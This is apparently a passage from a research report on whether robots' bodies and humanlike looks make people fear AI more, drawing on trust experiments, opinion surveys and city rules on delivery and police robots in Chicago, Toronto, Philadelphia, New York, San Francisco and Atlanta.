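Evidence is mixed on the common belief that people in Japan are more comfortable with humanlike robots than people in Western countries. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite two studies in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did. In another study, Chinese participants had more negative attitudes towards robots than Americans did, while a further comparison of Japan and the United States found few differences.

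The pattern in the Italian and Dutch studies also appears in Japan. Ferrari and colleagues report that Japanese participants in earlier research saw androids as a greater threat than humanoids to humans and their identity. The finding that humanlike machines are less reassuring in dangerous situations held in Hong Kong, mainland China, the United States and the United Kingdom. Culture may affect how strongly people react, but little evidence suggests that it reverses the effect of human likeness.

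### Too much trust

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. It is dangerous because people may let a robot lift a frail relative when it can't do so safely, or tell it things they would not want its maker to know. Overtrust could also lead to rules that are too lax.

In the bank experiment, Aubel and colleagues described the same fictitious bank to everyone, so participants had no reason to think that Pepper would protect their data better than Ethon 2. They were still less concerned about their privacy when they saw Pepper. Aubel and colleagues advise banks to choose robots like Pepper because customers react to them least negatively. A bank that took this advice could reduce its customers' concern without improving its data protection.

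Chan and Li similarly recommend that companies with humanlike products play down physically dangerous scenarios in their advertisements and emphasise other qualities, such as a self-driving car's smooth ride. This might reassure customers, but would also make it harder for them to judge how the product performs in an emergency.

People who know little about a subject may be at the greatest risk of trusting AI too much. In the chatbot experiment, perceived human likeness was more strongly linked to trust among people who knew little about finance. Reani and colleagues also cite research in which people rated AI-generated medical advice as more trustworthy than advice from doctors, whether or not the AI was correct. Emotional attachment can add to the risk, and Chinese regulators have drafted a rule about it.

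A robot's appearance is only one source of overtrust. Radka and colleagues told participants to assume that every robot had been extensively tested and had US Food and Drug Administration approval. Several participants gave this as their reason for trusting the humanoid, even with intimate tasks such as dressing. Official approval can therefore make people trust a robot whatever it looks like, which is useful if the tests are good but otherwise dangerous.

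A rule about appearance can be a reasonable response to some of these problems. RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project, recommended that robots should not deceive people, including by their appearance. If someone talking to an android mistakes it for a human, its appearance contributes to the harm, so a rule requiring a visible mark would fit the problem.

### Looks compared with ability and autonomy

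Experiments have produced mixed results on whether looks alone make a robot seem threatening. Participants in the Italian and Dutch studies rated androids as more threatening than other robots, although they had no information about what the androids could do. In the American experiment, the android seemed more threatening only when people also heard that robots could outperform humans.

One likely reason is that participants answered different questions. The Italian and Dutch participants judged the robots in the pictures, whereas the Americans judged robots in general after watching a film that showed many of them. An unsettling face may lower people's opinion of one robot without changing their view of robots in general. Since laws usually apply to whole categories of machines, the American results are more relevant to regulation.

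Beliefs about autonomy changed people's view of robots in general and increased opposition to research, without any reported change in the robots' looks. Superior ability had a similar effect only when people saw an android. Beliefs about control therefore probably matter more than human likeness for humanoids, while looks and believed ability seem to reinforce each other for androids. These conclusions are tentative because none of these experiments varied looks and autonomy together, and neither of the American experiments asked about a specific restriction.

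If people mainly worry that a robot might not obey, restricting faces or human body shapes would not reduce that worry. Requiring that a person nearby can always stop the robot would address it and also prevent some injuries.

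## Does AI with a body worry people more than AI without one?

A body does not in itself seem to make an AI system more worrying. When researchers give the same job to a physical robot and to an agent on a screen or speaker, people usually trust the robot at least as much. In surveys, self-driving cars tend to cause more concern than chatbots, but this may be because of the job rather than the body, since a car can crash and kill its passengers.

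### Robots compared with screens and voices

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which people found physical robots more persuasive and appealing than agents on a screen, although other experiments did not reproduce the effect. In one study it cites, Bainbridge and colleagues had a robot suggest odd actions, such as throwing books into the trash. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. They may have trusted it more or found it awkward to refuse.

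Biswas and Murray (2026), in *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors against the humanoid robot Pepper and against Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Average trust was 4.18 for Pepper and 3.87 for Alexa, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants said Pepper's gestures and expressions made the game seem fairer, and they worried more about privacy with Alexa. However, the two products differ in much more than having a body, and a game of gestures suits a robot with hands.

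Holbrook and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which 135 participants worked with either a life-size humanoid robot or an animated humanoid of the same height projected on a screen. In a simulated drone operation, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. The humanoid agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

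When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The physical robot had no detectably greater influence than the projected one, but this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval allows for an effect of the body about a quarter as large as the effect of the disagreement. In their ratings, which are more relevant to fear, participants considered the physical robot slightly more intelligent and lifelike than the projection but did not rate it significantly less safe.

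Another experiment, with about 200 people, used a scenario in which an automated car had an accident. The car's assistant was either a humanoid robot or just a voice. People considered the car less risky with the robot than with just the voice, though the effect was small (equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.3). They also reported more trust in the car on a single question, but not on two longer questionnaires. People blamed the car more when the robot never spoke than when it talked to the passenger. In two similar experiments by the same team, the robot made no significant difference to blame or to a questionnaire measure of trust.

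In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four voices that varied in how humanlike they sounded. The body and the voice both affected how humanlike the agent seemed, but neither had a significant effect on trust. People saw the robot only on video, so the experiment could not test the effect of its physical presence.

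In all of these experiments, a body either increased trust or made no clear difference. But the robots played a game, gave advice or kept a passenger informed, and none did anything likely to injure anyone. A person can also trust a robot's advice and still be afraid that its arms could hurt them.

### Surveys about robots, cars and chatbots

In 2017 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, published a survey about machine learning. According to Rodriguez's *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, people in Britain were more afraid of AI in self-driving cars and household devices than of AI that diagnoses diseases or helps the police predict crime. The Royal Society explained that people worried about physical harm from embodied AI.

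The survey may have made software seem safer than it is. Julia Powles, a researcher whom Rodriguez cites, points out that participants read about a striking success in diagnosing breast cancer and were then confident that the technology would not misdiagnose anyone. A missed cancer is also a physical harm, but it may be harder to picture than a robot hitting someone.

A more recent survey covers both robots and chatbots. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 3,513 UK residents gave their views on eight uses of AI in late 2024. The results for six of them were:

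| Use of AI | Concerned | See it as beneficial | Most common specific worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 75% | 45% | Unreliable (69%) |
| Mental health chatbots | 63% | 36% | Loss of human interaction (68%) |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 59% | 47% | Overreliance on technology (60%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 58% | 55% | Loss of human interaction (82%) |
| General-purpose language models | 47% | 63% | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking (66%) |
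| Facial recognition in policing | 39% | 91% | Overreliance on technology (57%) |

The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes from its survey that people are more concerned about robotics than about other technologies. The results support this for driverless cars, but robotic care assistants caused slightly less concern than mental health chatbots or welfare software. The survey's closest comparison of similar jobs with and without a body is between care robots and chatbots, since both are used to support vulnerable people. The comparison is rough, because lifting patients is different work from talking with them.

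Respondents' specific worries partly support the Royal Society's explanation. 59% thought robotic care assistants might be unsafe, but more (82%) worried that patients would miss out on human contact, which could also happen with software. 53% worried about job cuts. NatCen, the research organisation whose panel supplied the participants, reports that 62% of left-wing respondents worried about job losses from care robots, compared with 44% of right-wing respondents. Both groups read about the same robots, so the robots' form can't explain this difference.

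### Has the spread of chatbots changed the order?

Driverless cars were already unpopular before chatbots became common. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the first wave of the survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 17 uses of AI, six of which appeared again in the second wave. Of those six, driverless cars were the only one for which concern outweighed perceived benefits in the first wave. By late 2024, concern also outweighed benefits for welfare software and, narrowly, for care robots. Concern about welfare software had risen from 44% to 59%, even though it has no body. The samples differed somewhat between the two waves, so small changes are unreliable.

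Chatbots have changed what people think AI is. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. In an earlier British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, about a quarter of people equated AI with robots. The countries and questions differ, but many Americans now probably think of chatbots when a poll asks them about "AI".

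In *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026), 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Americans are also wary of self-driving cars. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car* (2026), 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% were unenthusiastic about the development of such cars.

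The 71% and 52% figures don't show that cars worry Americans more than AI in general, because one question is about riding in a particular machine and the other is about a whole technology. Wording matters for robots too. Trade Magazin's *Twenty-two out of a hundred Hungarians are afraid of humanoid robots* reports a much lower figure, from a question about fear rather than discomfort. The British survey is better for ranking because it asked the same people the same questions about each use. It suggests that driverless cars still worry people most, but that people no longer consistently worry more about robots than about chatbots, if they ever did.

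### Self-driving cars among 71 possible uses and effects of AI

The ranking also depends on which uses a survey includes. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them. The scales run from −100 to +100, where higher numbers mean greater risk or a more positive overall opinion:

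| In ten years, AI... | Perceived risk | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −66.1 |
| determines warfare | 66.4 | −50.6 |
| administers justice | 64.6 | −43.3 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 58.0 | −45.5 |
| flies airplanes | 37.0 | −7.2 |
| drives cars | 36.1 | 3.6 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 16.0 |
| talks with people in elderly care | −5.9 | 18.1 |
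| Average of all 71 | 34.7 | −19.7 |

Self-driving cars ranked only 40th for perceived risk, close to the average. People saw more risk in software that judges court cases or decides who gets a job, although neither needs a body. They did rate self-driving cars as riskier than AI medical diagnosis, as people had in the Royal Society's survey. Driverless cars probably came first in that British survey partly because its list didn't include warfare, criminal misuse or automated judges.

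None of the 71 statements mentioned robots by name, so the survey can't rank humanoids or delivery robots. A statement about warfare might make one person think of armed robots and another of software that selects targets. Brauner and colleagues compared the public with AI experts and found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit overall. The disagreements they highlight concern legal and political decisions, which are also uses that don't need a body.

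Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the same statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. Average perceived risk was 18.4 in the German group and 3.5 in the Chinese group. Self-driving cars scored 0.0 in both groups, while AI in warfare scored 71.1 in Germany and 37.0 in China.

These results suggest that the Chinese participants were less worried about AI overall, but provide little evidence about individual uses. Each person again rated only 15 statements, so an average of about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each one. In the larger German survey, the average risk rating for self-driving cars was 36.1 rather than zero, which shows how far such a small group can differ from the wider population. Both groups were also highly educated and came from the researchers' personal networks.

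### Why surveys and experiments give different answers

Participants in the experiments were users who judged how well a robot they met helped or entertained them. Survey respondents may instead think as citizens, about machines that strangers will operate nearby. Similarly, Radka and colleagues found that people objected more to robots' effects on society than to robots in their own lives.

But this can't be the whole explanation. When Pew asked people how they would feel about riding in a driverless car themselves, as users, most still said they would be uncomfortable. A passenger benefits from the ride but also depends on the car to avoid a crash.

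The amount of harm a machine can do explains more of the pattern. Pepper was safe to play with, and the humanoid in the drone experiment, which gave advice about a simulated missile, posed little danger to the participant. Cars and aircraft, by contrast, are heavy and fast. An assistant robot inside an automated car adds almost nothing to its danger, so it makes sense that the robot did not raise perceived risk.

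Physical danger doesn't account for every objection either. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a US survey in which 32% of respondents said they would choose a human driver even if a robotaxi were cheaper and guaranteed safe. Some may have doubted the guarantee. Others may have wanted to protect drivers' jobs or preferred human company, as many people in Britain did for care.

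People may also worry more about machines they have to encounter. In a US survey by Breakwater Strategy and YouGov, reported in *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026), most people would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots at the self-checkout. If people worried mainly about the number of jobs lost, whether customers can see the robots should make little difference. However, the robots would also do different work in the two places, and customers may not want a machine near them while they pay. The survey doesn't show whether they would mind a screen at the self-checkout less than a robot.

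People can also oppose something physical near their homes without becoming more afraid of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), opposition to a nearby data centre rose by 12 points in four months to 61%, while Americans' broader views of AI stayed the same. Data centres are not embodied AI, and residents have practical complaints about them. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* (2026) mentions water shortages, higher utility bills and worse air quality. Residents could similarly come to oppose a delivery robot that blocks the pavement, even if they think it is harmless.

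To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare machines that do the same job. They could describe to people a medication reminder that comes from a phone, a small speaker or a wheeled robot, keeping the error rate and data collection the same. If the robot still seemed riskier, its body would be a plausible reason. They could then give the robot an arm to see whether people worry more once it can also hurt them.

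### Does familiarity reduce worry?

If people fear robots mainly because robots are new, the fear should fade with repeated exposure, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation could explain part of the gap between experiments and surveys, because participants in an experiment have at least met the machine or seen it at work, whereas most survey respondents have to imagine it. For example, in Pew Research Center (2026), only 5% of US adults said they ever ride in a driverless car.

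The evidence on robots is thin. Meeting the four-legged robot Spot did not seem to reassure people. People who watched an automated car have an accident became less willing to use such cars, and their average rating fell from 36.6 to 26.0. This happened whether or not the car had a robot assistant. Experience can increase worry if the machine performs badly.

The share of Europeans with a generally positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in late 2014, according to Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots*. But few Europeans can have dealt with robots regularly, so the decline is a poor test of whether people become more comfortable with robots as they get used to them.

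Chatbots are a better test of how familiarity with AI affects worry, though they don't test familiarity with machine bodies. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that Pew found the share of US adults who use them rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) found that concern about AI's risks had risen in every age group since 2020.

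These trends don't prove that using AI makes people more worried, because users might have become calmer while news about jobs or fraud alarmed everyone else. Comparisons between groups are more informative, but they don't clearly show that people worry less as they get used to AI either. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, people with few digital skills were less concerned about language models than the public as a whole (38% versus 47%), although they were also less likely to see benefits.

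King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* suggests that people can be comfortable with AI and still think it risky. Generation Z respondents were more likely than older groups to use AI regularly, and they called themselves "confident" and "excited" about it. But they still thought it had more risks than benefits and were more likely to limit their use. Baby boomers more often felt "angry" or "nervous". If people react to robots in the same way, they may stop feeling uneasy around them and still consider them a danger to society.

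Studying workers who share a building with robots would be a stronger test, since they meet the machines every day and often have no choice. Researchers could survey the staff of a warehouse before the robots arrive, a month later and after a year, and compare them with staff at a similar warehouse that has none. They should ask about fear of injury and fear of job loss separately, because a worker might become less afraid of being hurt by a robot but more worried about being replaced by it.

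### Demand for rules without a body

People want AI regulated even when nobody mentions a robot, so the second step of the chain, in which worried people call for restrictions, doesn't require a frightening body. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of US adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the UK, 72% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first wave. These questions were about AI in general, so they don't show whether people want stricter rules for embodied AI.

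The German survey gives some idea of what those rules might be. In it, 45.3% of participants chose human control and supervision as the most important focus for governing AI, while only 4.7% chose robustness and security. A requirement that a person be able to overrule the system could apply to both a delivery robot and software that rejects job applicants.

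## From public complaint to city rules: delivery robots and police robots

Several cities have restricted small delivery robots with friendly faces, mainly because the robots get in people's way. Appearance seems to have mattered more in New York, where the police stopped using a four-legged robot in 2021. Fear can increase support for restricting AI, but people also support restrictions for other reasons.

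### Does fear increase support for rules?

Johanna Roniger tested the link between fear and demand for rules in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read articles about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

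The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people thought AI posed an extremely high risk to humanity's survival, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who thought the risk was extremely low was a third of the control group's.

Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. People who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation would be effective.

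The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article increased support for a pause the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one.

These results support the second step of the chain, in which perceived risk raises demand for restriction. They also indicate that frightened people are more likely to want a rule if they think it will work. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants may have wanted so little done about handguns because they doubted that more laws would help. Fear may also make people favour halting a technology over supervising it, which would make disproportionate rules more likely.

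The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than the articles' tone may have influenced readers. Roniger also acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. And the articles were about catastrophes caused by AI in general, while someone who fears human extinction may want very different rules from someone who steps around a robot on the way to work.

### Early limits in San Francisco and Toronto

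San Francisco voted in December 2017 to ban delivery robots from most pavements and tightly restrict them elsewhere. According to *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* (Wessling, 2021), the rules kept companies from operating there until 2019, when one received the first permit to test deliveries. The limits were a precaution, since the robots did not yet have much of a safety record. They may have been sensible, but a city that allows hardly any robots learns little about whether it needs such limits.

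Toronto's ban began with the city's accessibility advisory committee, which worried that robots would endanger children, older people and people with limited mobility or vision. The proposal covered any automated or remote-controlled device that did not run on muscle power or carry a passenger, and it set a fine of $150. The robots then on Toronto's pavements were small, pink and all named Geoffrey. Human operators controlled them from miles away. The Canadian magazine Policy Options reports that the council adopted the ban in December 2021 and that Ottawa restricted the robots soon afterwards.

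Canadian cities had seen only a few incidents by then. Stronger evidence of a problem comes from the United States. In a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021, researchers recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, most of them the robots' fault. In 2019 a woman in Pittsburgh said a robot had blocked her wheelchair as she tried to get off a busy road, leaving her in the street when the traffic light turned green.

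Toronto's ban fits this danger because it prevents robots from blocking people's way. It is disproportionate if milder rules would have been enough. The ban was a response to a proposed ten-year pilot programme that would have limited robots to 10 km/h, required lights, brakes, insurance and audible signals, and made robots yield to pedestrians. These conditions were better suited to preventing collisions than to keeping pavements accessible, because a robot that broke down on a ramp could still block it. The city could have tried a minimum pavement width or a limit on the number of robots before banning them.

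### Chicago's pilot programme

Chicago approved a pilot programme in 2022. Its transport department wanted to find out whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users" (City of Chicago, 2022). Coco Robotics started deliveries in late 2024, and Serve Robotics followed with 50 robots in September 2025. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).

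The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of robot travel in 2025. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* describes a man who needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. A Serve representative said the man had walked away with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag, possibly in the same accident. In *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025), a restaurant worker says a robot ran into the back of her leg.

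One injury requiring stitches in 30,000 miles would be a rate of about 33 per million miles. But because the rate is based on a single injury, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 186 per million miles, which is too wide to tell whether the robots are safer or more dangerous than bicycles.

Serve compares its robots with cars instead, and told Jordan that they carry 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. This is a good argument for replacing car deliveries, but cars don't normally drive on pavements, so the robots could make Chicago's streets safer overall while making its pavements more dangerous.

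A resident named Josh Robertson started a petition against the programme. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that the petition had more than 2,350 signatures by December 8, 2025. By May 2026 it had over 4,300, and people had used its form to describe more than 1,000 incidents, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incident count is not comparable with the companies' handful of reports, partly because it includes complaints about blocked pavements and covers a different period.

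Robertson wanted the city to pause the programme until it had released its findings on safety and disabled access, held a public hearing that also covered jobs, and set clear rules. He did not ask for a permanent ban. Someone who was not afraid of the robots could sign because they wanted to see the evidence first.

In early 2026 both companies wanted to expand throughout the 1st Ward, one of the city's 50 council districts. The ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, sent residents an online survey, and 83.7% of those who responded strongly disagreed with the expansion. Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots* reports almost 500 respondents, which is about 1% of a typical ward's population. People annoyed by the robots had more reason to respond than people who hardly noticed them, so the true level of opposition may be much lower.

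La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco stay in the part of the ward where it already operated. In his announcement, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (1st Ward Newsletter, 2026), he mentioned concerns about safety and accessibility and called the overall opinion "unequivocal". This is good evidence for the third step of the chain, in which public demand changes the rules, but the survey did not establish how many opponents were afraid.

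The decision also came about six weeks before the city's most dramatic accidents. On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and a Coco robot did the same at another shelter two days later. Nobody was hurt, but videos of the crashes spread widely. This would have been a likely moment for an availability cascade to produce a ban, but Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve.

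The Serve robot crashed after three of its sensors failed at once, and the company made its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco blamed its robot's crash on poor light and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter, and told its operators never to do that again.

Complaints have continued, but the programme has kept growing. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco apologises after a group of its robots all changed route at the same time and blocked a pavement. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that the service now covers three more neighbourhoods with over 48,000 residents. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it.

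La Spata's decision addresses the main complaint reasonably well, since fewer robots will block fewer pavements. It is also much milder than Toronto's ban. Its main weakness is that it does nothing about how the existing robots behave.

### Philadelphia's proposals

In March 2026, Uber introduced delivery robots in central Philadelphia that weigh 150 pounds (68 kg) and can display heart-shaped eyes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* reports that Councilmember Jeffery Young proposed charging companies a $1,000 surcharge for every delivery by a pavement robot. State Representative Ben Waxman asked the council to keep robots off the most congested pavements, or at least to identify and protect high-risk areas such as narrow pavements.

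The surcharge would effectively end the service, because nobody would pay $1,000 to have a meal delivered. It would not vary with the robot's weight or how crowded the street was. In the same package, Young proposed only rider licences and a registry for electric bicycles, which are faster than the robots. The surcharge would be disproportionate unless the robots turn out to be far more harmful than the bicycles.

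Waxman's proposal fits the complaints better, because robots obstruct most where there is least room. It may also be easier to defend in court, because a 2020 state law prevents cities from adding their own licensing requirements for delivery robots but lets them restrict robots that pose a safety hazard.

Neither proposal addresses collisions at speed, which may be the most serious physical danger. According to Wessling, Pennsylvania allows delivery robots to travel at up to 12 mph (19 km/h). Policy Options cites crash tests showing that 60 kg robots travelling at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 68 kg robot at 19 km/h would hit with about 3.4 times as much energy as the robots in those tests. Uber's robots are slow in practice, so a lower legal limit would cost the company little, and it would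 prevent Uber from speeding them up later.

### Five kinds of objection

People give several reasons for opposing delivery robots, and each calls for a different rule:

| Reason | Typical complaint | A rule that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Robots trip people or run into them | Limits on speed and weight |
| Disabled access | Robots block ramps, crossings and narrow pavements | Minimum pavement width, limits on numbers, prompt removal of stalled robots |
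| Jobs | Robots replace human couriers | Support for couriers who lose work |
| Privacy | Robots film everyone they pass | Limits on keeping and sharing footage |
| Dislike | Robots don't belong on the pavement | A public vote or consultation on whether to allow them |

Obstruction was the most common theme in Robertson's early incident reports, according to CBS News. A blocked pavement is a nuisance for most people, but it can force a wheelchair user into the road. Blind pedestrians may trip over a robot or damage their canes. Café tables also take up space on the pavement, but they usually stay in the same place, so blind residents can learn where they are.

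The robots can also help disabled people, some of whom find it easier to get food when a robot delivers it. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco now shares its robots' data on obstacles with a navigation app for blind people. The data could help warn users about a fallen scooter, but sharing it does not give wheelchair users more room to pass.

Injuries are rarer than blocked pavements but can be serious. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone.

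The privacy concern also has a factual basis. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and 404 Media reports that Serve gave footage from one of its robots to the Los Angeles police in 2023.

It is harder to tell how much of the opposition comes from dislike of the machines. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage*, a resident who had never liked the robots says first that they take people's jobs, and then that they are dangerous. These may be the reasons she dislikes them, or she may have found them afterward. People also have an incentive to talk about safety, because officials are more likely to act on a danger than on a dislike. Someone knocked over three Serve robots in Chicago in December 2025, which suggests hostility but doesn't show the reason for it.

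### What friendly faces show about physical form

Companies have tried to make these robots likeable. In Chicago, Serve's robots have names such as Valerie and Cassius, and headlights that look like eyes. The company called them "friendly sidewalk robots" when it announced their arrival. The public opposition in Chicago and Philadelphia suggests that robots don't have to look frightening to provoke it.

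Some people find the robots charming, and one pedestrian in Philadelphia petted one. Robertson, a Star Wars fan, was also pleased at first and thought, "Finally, droids are here". He changed his mind after one came towards him and his family on a walk with its bright headlights, and they instinctively moved out of its way. He compared it to a vehicle driving in a space for pedestrians. His objection was partly to the robot's physical form, but he objected to how it moved and how much space it took up rather than to an ugly or humanlike appearance.

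An experiment supports the idea that a friendly design has mixed effects. In *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, Schneider, Billah and Fitter showed 100 people a photograph and three short videos of one of two delivery robots, Starship or Dax. Starship is a white box on six wheels, about 60 cm long, wide and high. Dax is taller and has a head that can nod and animated eyes that can turn into hearts.

People rated Dax as warmer and more competent. The paper reports very large effect sizes (above 2) for these differences, but its p-values imply a Cohen's d of only about 0.5 for warmth and 0.4 for competence. Discomfort ratings did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the friendlier design made people more comfortable.

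Dax also raised different concerns. None of the 50 people who saw Starship thought it could manipulate people socially, but some of those who saw Dax did. The Dax group put a higher priority on deleting personal data, perhaps because the camera in its head was easy to see. The Starship group cared more about learning what data the robot collected. But people who saw Dax were more likely to say that it could not harm anyone unless someone programmed it to, although they had no information about its safety record.

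The robots differed in height, sound and movement as well as friendliness, so the experiment cannot show which feature caused each reaction. Schneider and colleagues also did not ask whether people wanted restrictions. But the results suggest that a face can change which rules people care about without changing how uncomfortable the robot makes them.

These cases show that people will campaign against a harmless-looking robot if it gets in their way. Appearance may still matter, and Chicago might have had more opposition if its robots had looked like large insects. But having a body at all seems to matter most for delivery robots, because software can't block a pavement.

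### New York's robot dog

The New York Police Department leased a four-legged Spot robot and called it Digidog. It was unarmed, and officers used it to inspect dangerous places from a distance. Videos of it at a home invasion in the Bronx and at a public housing building in Manhattan caused an outcry in early 2021. That April, the department ended its $94,000 lease several months early.

There is direct evidence that the robot's form mattered. A spokesman for Mayor Bill de Blasio welcomed the decision and called the robot creepy and alienating. Police forces had used wheeled and tracked bomb-disposal robots for decades without a comparable reaction.

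But critics also objected to the cost, to surveillance and to the use of such technology in poorer neighbourhoods. These objections came less than a year after nationwide protests against police violence. A senior police official said the robot had become a target for people who wanted to argue about race and surveillance. The robot's form may have drawn attention to a machine that people opposed for other reasons. To test this, someone would have to send a tracked robot with the same cameras into the same building and see whether people objected as strongly.

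The robot's return also suggests that form was not decisive. The robots looked much the same as before, but the new mayor, Eric Adams, strongly supported police technology. In April 2023 he announced that the police would buy two of them for about $750,000.

The robot withdrawn in 2021 was not known to have hurt anyone. Withdrawing it also did little to address concerns about surveillance, since the police kept their drones and fixed cameras. A rule on when officers may film inside people's homes, and how long they may keep the footage, would have covered all of these devices. However, giving up one leased robot was a small loss, so the decision was more clearly a poor match for the concerns than a disproportionate response to them.

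### Robots and lethal force

San Francisco's dispute was about what police could do with robots they already had. On November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and other options would not work. The police said they might use the robots to deliver explosives but had no plans to fit them with guns. After protests and national news coverage, the board reversed its position on December 6 and banned police from using robots to kill while a committee reconsidered the policy.

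The robots were mostly ordinary machines for bomb disposal and reconnaissance. They had not changed when the protests began, so the proposed use of force best explains the protests. Critics called them "killer robots", a phrase that suggests an autonomous machine from a film, although a human officer would have decided whether to kill. Fictional images may have strengthened the opposition without being its main cause.

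More recent proposals also focus on force. The NYC Council (2026) is considering a bill to stop the police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way that is substantially likely to injure someone. In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari proposed stopping the police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. Abusaid (2026) reports in *‘Robots with guns’* that Bakhtiari got the idea from a speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "autonomous warfare command". The Atlanta council debated the measure on October 19. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* that the measure prohibits armed robots.

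Bakhtiari used imagery of robot bodies to argue for her proposal, promising that Atlanta would not have "robots with guns" or replace its officers with RoboCop. But the proposal would restrict a machine's ability to kill without human oversight, whatever its shape. It would apply to an armed drone as well as a humanoid, but not to an unarmed robot dog. It would probably not have prevented San Francisco's original policy, because a person would have controlled the city's robots. New York's bill would have prevented that policy, since it covers any armed police robot.

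There is no long record of injuries to support these rules. Atlanta's police had no autonomous weapons when Bakhtiari made her proposal. In the best-known American case, Dallas police in 2016 used a remote-controlled robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman who had murdered five officers. Supporters of armed robots can argue that a ban would force officers to risk their lives in a similar situation. Opponents can answer that police may use deadly force more readily when they are not in danger.

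There isn't yet enough experience to settle that argument, but the bans at least target the source of the danger, which is the weapon or the lack of human control over it. They also take little away from police departments as long as those departments have no armed robots. New York's bill would have the greater downside of the two if an attack like the one in Dallas happened again, because it would forbid even a robot under an officer's direct control.

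## Are the rules for self-driving vehicles out of proportion to their risk?

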